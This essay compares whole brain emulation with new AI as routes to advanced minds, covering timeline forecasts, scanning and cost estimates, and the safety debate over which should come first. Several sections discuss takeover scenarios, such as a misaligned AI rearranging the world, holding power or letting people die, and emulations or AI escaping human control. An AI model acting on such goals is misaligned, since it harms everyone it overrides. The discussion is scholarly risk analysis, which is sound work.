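Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they once did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, all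 its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

| What arrives | Source of the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers | *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | 2027 |
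| AI that does most valuable work as well as people | markets and computing models, in Sarma and colleagues | 2030s |
| AI better than people at every task | 2023 survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2047 |
| A generic human emulation | Schons | late 2040s, if all goes well |
| A human emulation | Sandberg | 2064, if ever |
| A human emulation | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 |

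AI forecasts also depend on the definition. The researchers who forecast 2047 for AI gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology. Even so, emulation would come first only if AI took until about 2047 and Schons's optimistic date were right. That is even less likely because far more effort goes into AI. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, with annual funding in the low tens of millions.

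*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* gives a separate reason to expect AI before uploading. Anyone trying to emulate a brain would have to understand how it learns, and somebody would probably use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI before the emulation was finished. Very fast brain mapping could weaken this argument by providing the wiring before anyone understood how the brain learns. But without the rules for how connections change, an emulation built from that wiring could not learn.

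### What AI would speed up

If superhuman AI arrives before uploading, it could do much of the remaining work, most clearly tracing and proofreading. Schons reports that Google's PATHFINDER software implies an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people. Better AI could remove the need for any human labour.

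AI could also choose more informative experiments and write faster simulations. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and that simulating them instead with current algorithms would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, or $100 billion to $1 trillion. Simulation therefore needs far better algorithms before it can replace much laboratory work. Nobody knows whether a million measurements would be enough.

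Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a project would take time *T* without AI, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the project takes

*T*(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is about 22 years away. If AI made half of the work instantaneous, the other half would still take 11 years. To finish in one year, AI would have to eliminate about 95 percent of the time. That is possible if most of the 22 years would be spent waiting for money, inventions and trained staff, but much less likely if they would be spent on laboratory work.

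### The one-year estimate

The memo tries to find the shortest possible schedule by counting only steps that have to happen in the physical world:

| Step | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the update rules | 3–12 | each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 | scanning a brain, checking behaviour and fixing mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 | fixing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue |
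| Total | 7–20 | |

The memo gives six months as the very optimistic limit. Its shortest estimates for the steps add up to seven months, so some steps would have to overlap. The six-month figure also assumes that simulations mostly work, that every step succeeds the first time, and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. The memo's more realistic figure is over a year. If each attempt at a step had an even chance of working, and every repeat took as long as the first try, the average total time would be 14 to 40 months.

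Two parts of the schedule look too short. According to the memo, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, so scanning it in three months would take about 64,000. Factories make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and on the fastest schedule all 64,000 would have to be ready within five months. The memo treats this as a modest industrial job that can run alongside the neuron experiments. That may be true in an economy that superhuman AI has already transformed, but it probably isn't true in today's economy.

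The other problem is how long the mouse test would take. Watching an emulated mouse for a whole lifetime, to catch slow faults in the update rules, would take nearly five months even at the memo's rough speed limit for a human emulation, five times natural speed. A cautious team might then want to test a monkey.

### Whether AI could find a better scanner

The memo's weakest assumption is that even superhuman AI probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan. The memo considers two alternatives. One X-ray method can image fixed tissue at better than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in samples tens of micrometres across, and imaging a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years. DNA barcodes could make it possible to map the brain's wiring by sequencing, but viruses would first have to carry them into every neuron of a living brain, so the method wouldn't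 work for anyone already preserved.

The author dismisses more exotic methods, while admitting to not having tried very hard, because "the information-theoretic constraints appear brutal". That may be true for a living brain, which the scanner must not damage, but the constraints are much weaker for a preserved one. Moving the data is again the easy part, even in a month. Getting a sensor to every synapse is still difficult, but in dead tissue that is an engineering problem as far as anyone knows.

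Advocates of molecular nanotechnology think they know how to solve this problem. McKenzie and colleagues describe proposals by Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas in which tiny machines take a preserved brain apart layer by layer, recording where its atoms or molecules are. The machines could then rebuild the brain with the damage repaired, and the same record could presumably be used to create an emulation. This doesn't seem to break any known physical law, and most of the practitioners thought it would work with both fixed and unfixed brains.

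Nobody has built anything close to these machines, though, so the schedule would have to start with the time needed to invent them. They also wouldn't speed up biology. Observing a synaptic change that takes three weeks would still take three weeks, unless a simulation is good enough to replace the experiment. Even an instant scanner would remove only two to four months from the human step and perhaps some weeks from the mouse step. So the memo could be wrong about scanners and still roughly right that the whole job takes about a year.

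Nanotechnology this good might also make uploading less attractive. Someone who could have their own brain repaired and wake up in a healthy body would have less reason to become software.

### What people alive today would need

If AI arrives as early as the AI Futures Project expects and then needs a few years to deliver uploading, most people alive today could wait for it, and only those who die first would need preservation. If the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125 is right, a baby born now would be about 99 by then, and almost everyone alive today would need preservation.

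For those people, preservation has to work. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory make an emulation from a successfully preserved brain, using recordings only from other members of the species. The storage organisation also has to survive, and McKenzie's practitioners gave a 33 percent chance that its failure would prevent revival. Then the AI has to serve human wishes, and someone has to want to pay. If the last two chances were 70 and 50 percent, the overall chance would be about 9 percent. The four chances aren't independent, because an AI that served people well would probably also make scanning cheaper, and a shorter wait would give the storage organisation less time to fail.

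Even if AI were willing to do the work, the first customers would face a long queue. A plant with 64,000 microscopes that took three months per brain could scan four people a year. If its equipment cost $10 billion and lasted three to five years, each scan would cost $500 million to $830 million before labour and chemicals. AI-run factories could build thousands more plants, but somebody would have to decide that scanning dead people's brains was a better use of the factories than helping to cure patients.

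## Would it be better for emulations or new AI to come first?

Forecasters expect new AI to arrive well before the first human emulation. Some people who worry about AI think we would be safer if the first minds to outthink us were copies of people. Others agree, but think that trying to make emulations come first would do more harm than good.

### The case for emulations first

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk prepared with Carl Shulman, starts from the worry that a very capable AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. Designing goals that are safe for people is hard, whereas an emulation would start with a human's goals. We also know roughly what people can do and how they go wrong, so governments could prepare before the first emulation started running.

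Emulations could then work on making new AI safe. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If the leading project in an AI race had a similar lead and could run its emulated researchers at 1,000 times natural speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to get the design right. Computers would also seem 1,000 times slower to them, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

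The 4,000 years depend on hardware that nobody has. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times natural speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 subjective years. At $75,000 an hour, one emulation running at natural speed would cost as much as 375 human researchers at $200 an hour. The project couldn't trust all 375 as much as the person it trusted most, but it isn't obvious that it would need to.

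Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could also teach us enough about human nature to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what people want. The memo objects that language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. This seems right for most questions. An emulation might still show how someone's values would change over centuries of reflection, but over such a long period, small errors in its update rules would also do the most damage.

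### Whether they would stay human

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was less convinced than Salamon that emulations would be safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives two of his doubts. Copying someone's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work, so the first profitable emulations might lack the original person's values. Even accurate emulations might not be safe, because people often aren't very nice. One member of the group proposed emulating elephants instead, because they don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

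Owners could also change an emulation after it was running. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Shulman's warning that developers could imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and a company would copy those. At a 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, wondered whether giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some advantage. Randal Koene raised the danger that the first person uploaded might be a bad one and might end up ruling everyone else. Wiley (2019) summarises both points in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*.

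These objections weaken the claim that emulations come with human values built in, because only accurate emulations that nobody had edited or selected for obedience would have them. They don't show that new AI would be any kinder. The memo adds that developers can already inspect and test language models in great detail, and that even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in such strange circumstances.

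### Two dangerous steps instead of one

A world run by emulations probably wouldn't last. Salamon accepts this, since emulated researchers could invent new AI faster than biological researchers could. Humanity would then go through two dangerous changes, first to emulations and later to new AI.

Bostrom gives some reasons to think the second change would be milder than if new AI had come first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and emulations might find it easier to control. The group that built the first emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop new AI without rushing. He concludes that emulation probably makes the first change safer, but it is unclear whether the two changes together would be safer than one.

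Some algebra shows what he is unsure about. Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, *b* the chance that the later change to new AI does, and *c* the chance if new AI comes first. Having emulations first is safer only if

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) < *c*

If *c* is 20 percent and *a* is 5 percent, *b* has to be below about 16 percent, so emulations would have to reduce the danger from new AI by about a fifth to make up for the danger they pose themselves.

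That assumes an attempt to build emulations would succeed. Suppose half the time the attempt led instead to AI based loosely on the brain, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Then *b* would have to be below about 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why so much of the argument is about what emulation research might produce by accident.

### What emulation research might give to AI

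Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected emulation research to help AI developers first, then to produce a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy. He thought AI that borrowed from the brain would be more dangerous than AI worked out from first principles, because its builders could succeed without understanding it. He compared this to passing an exam by copying from a classmate.

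*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in late 2026, develops the worry in more detail:

1. A human emulation must include whatever makes human brains so capable.
2. Researchers will work this out piece by piece, and some pieces will take much longer than others.
3. So for years they will be able to run parts of a brain without being able to run a person.
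4. AI companies could take those parts, enlarge them and train them for other purposes. The result might be very capable without being at all humane.

The post argues that a true emulation would be well worth the risk, but that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would be harmful, and most projects would stop somewhere in that range. Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make this worse, because it might produce something that passed for human for 30 seconds and then became steadily stranger.

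A cautious project could leave out the update rules and build only frozen emulations, but the author replies that these would be no more useful than a language model. A commenter on the post asked how long each emulated person would have to last for large groups of them to solve a problem as hard as AI safety. The author doubted that 30 minutes would be enough, thought five or ten hours might be, and guessed that a month probably would be. Emulations meant to work on AI safety would therefore need at least some of the update rules.

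Another reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so leaks from brain research hardly matter. The author answered that this undermines the reason for wanting emulations. If an emulated person could do something decisive that AI can't, then whoever built the emulation would have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. This is a good answer, but it also implies that the risk from leaks and the benefit of emulations both shrink as new AI overtakes people at more kinds of work without help from neuroscience. AI developers then have less to learn from the brain, and emulated researchers would have less to add.

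The author's main critic agrees about projects that aim at full emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The critic thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a map of the whole brain would add little to the thousands of small studies already done on the cortex. The map would be more useful for studying the circuits that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, which might help people design AI with good motives. Those circuits contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. The two mainly disagree about priorities. The author wants to delay AI for as long as possible, while the critic would accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for a better chance of making it safe.

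### The one-day estimate

The memo suggests that the danger is tiny. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of progress in AI, and that $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by 0.21 percent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. Of the major deep learning advances it lists, the most recent that drew heavily on neuroscience is the convolutional network, an image-recognition method from 1989.

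The post could still be right, because the memo estimates the effect of an average dollar, while the post is about a project that comes close to succeeding. Such a project would also cost far more than $100 million. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, and at the memo's rate even $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks. A single discovery about how the cortex learns could matter much more than the average suggests, or AI developers might already have a better way to do the same thing.

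At the 2019 workshop, Sandberg and Koene doubted that emulation would help AI much, since copying a brain requires a good account of how neurons behave but not necessarily a theory of intelligence. In the post's view, however, a project that avoided understanding the brain would never succeed. AI companies may try to learn from the brain before this is settled. According to the post, a company called Flourish has $500 million and is looking for the brain's "core algorithm". That is at least five times what the whole field of brain emulation receives in a year.

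### Which piece arrives last

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends on the order in which computing, scanning and neuroscience become ready. Sandberg sorted the successful runs of his 2014 forecasting model by which of these came last. The table gives the results for both sets of computing cost data he tried.

| Last to arrive | Warning beforehand | The first emulations | Share of runs |
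|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | long, because emulated animals come first | few and expensive | 56% or 32% |
| Scanning | some, because scanning plants take time to build | perhaps many copies of a few people | 8% or 17% |
| Neuroscience | perhaps none | perhaps a great many at once | 35% or 51% |

The shares differ so much between the two data sets that they are of little use as probabilities, but the descriptions are more useful. If computing comes last, society can watch emulated mice and monkeys for years while it waits for computers big enough to run a person. If neuroscience comes last, it could seem stuck and then suddenly succeed when cheap computers are already everywhere.

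Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are still slow enough to make its effects gradual. If the $940 million price of the hardware for one emulation halved every two years, it would fall to about $460,000 in 2048 and $1,800 in 2064. A million dollars would then buy hardware for more than 500 emulations.

They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them. Many people's scans would then be ready by the time neuroscientists understood brains well enough to use them, which would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to take over. This fits with the case for mapping the brain's wiring first. But it would mean protecting many scans from theft for years.

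Emulation could arrive abruptly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares developing it to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology. Years of getting better at picking locks would produce nothing, and then everything inside would become available at once.

### How the long run might look

| | Emulations lead | New AI leads and serves people | New AI leads and doesn't serve people |
|---|---|---|---|
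| People alive now | owners of shares and land get rich, but wages collapse | long, healthy lives are possible | they may all die |
| Minds like ours | survive at first, but competition may change them | survive if people want them to | survive only if the AI has a use for them |
| Who holds power | whoever controls the scans and the hardware | people, or a small group whom the AI obeys | the AI |
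| Uploading | available, at first only to the very rich | probably available a year or more after the AI | not by choice |

The first two cells in the bottom row are based on calculations, which estimate hardware costs and how quickly AI could finish the work. The other ten cells are based only on argument. The economic reasoning in the first column comes from Hanson, who assumed that no machine could do the work as cheaply as an emulation.

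The middle column, which looks best, includes some bad outcomes, because an AI that faithfully obeyed one dictator would also count as one that "serves people". Most people might be better off under a community of emulations with ordinary human disagreements than under such an AI. The first column includes bad outcomes too. A reader of the net-harm post pointed out that emulations who improved themselves would soon be far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

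The last column is bad for people already preserved as well as for the living. The preserved people could stay in storage until the power failed, or the AI could scan them for its own reasons.

Bostrom notes that someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to want fast progress, since those people will otherwise die of old age. *Superintelligence 27* adds that the same person should worry more about catastrophe once much longer lives become possible. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7 percent, die each year. Suppose a good AI would have saved all of them. Delaying it by a year would still be worthwhile, even for someone who ignored future generations, if the delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

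### What is left of the choice

Some researchers once saw emulation as a serious rival to other routes to human-level AI. In a survey from around the time of Bostrom's book, 46 percent of participants at conferences on general AI named it among the approaches likely to contribute most, but none of the respondents from a list of AI's 100 most cited authors did. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if it and new AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, and current forecasts place them at least a decade apart. For emulations to come first without help from advanced AI, governments would have to hold AI back until at least the late 2040s.

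Salamon mentioned another possibility, in which people use a limited, partly controlled AI to build emulations and the emulations then take charge of developing anything stronger. By the memo's one-year estimate, everyone would have to stop improving AI for at least that long. If such a pause had a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, the chance of its lasting *T* months would be

*e*^(−*hT*)

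The chance that a pause lasts at least 12 months is 37 percent if such pauses would last a year on average, and 90 percent if they would last ten years on average.

Spending money on emulation now would barely improve those odds. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would make emulations available about 0.3 months sooner. This helps only if the pause would have collapsed during that interval, which has at most a 0.9 percent chance. According to the memo, there is also only about a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would agree to pause. Both figures are guesses, but they would have to be far off for emulation to be a good way of reducing the danger from AI.

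Someone who simply wants to be uploaded has less reason to care which comes first. New AI that serves people could probably upload them before long, whereas in a world led by emulations, they might have to wait for a scanner while the first few uploads got rich.
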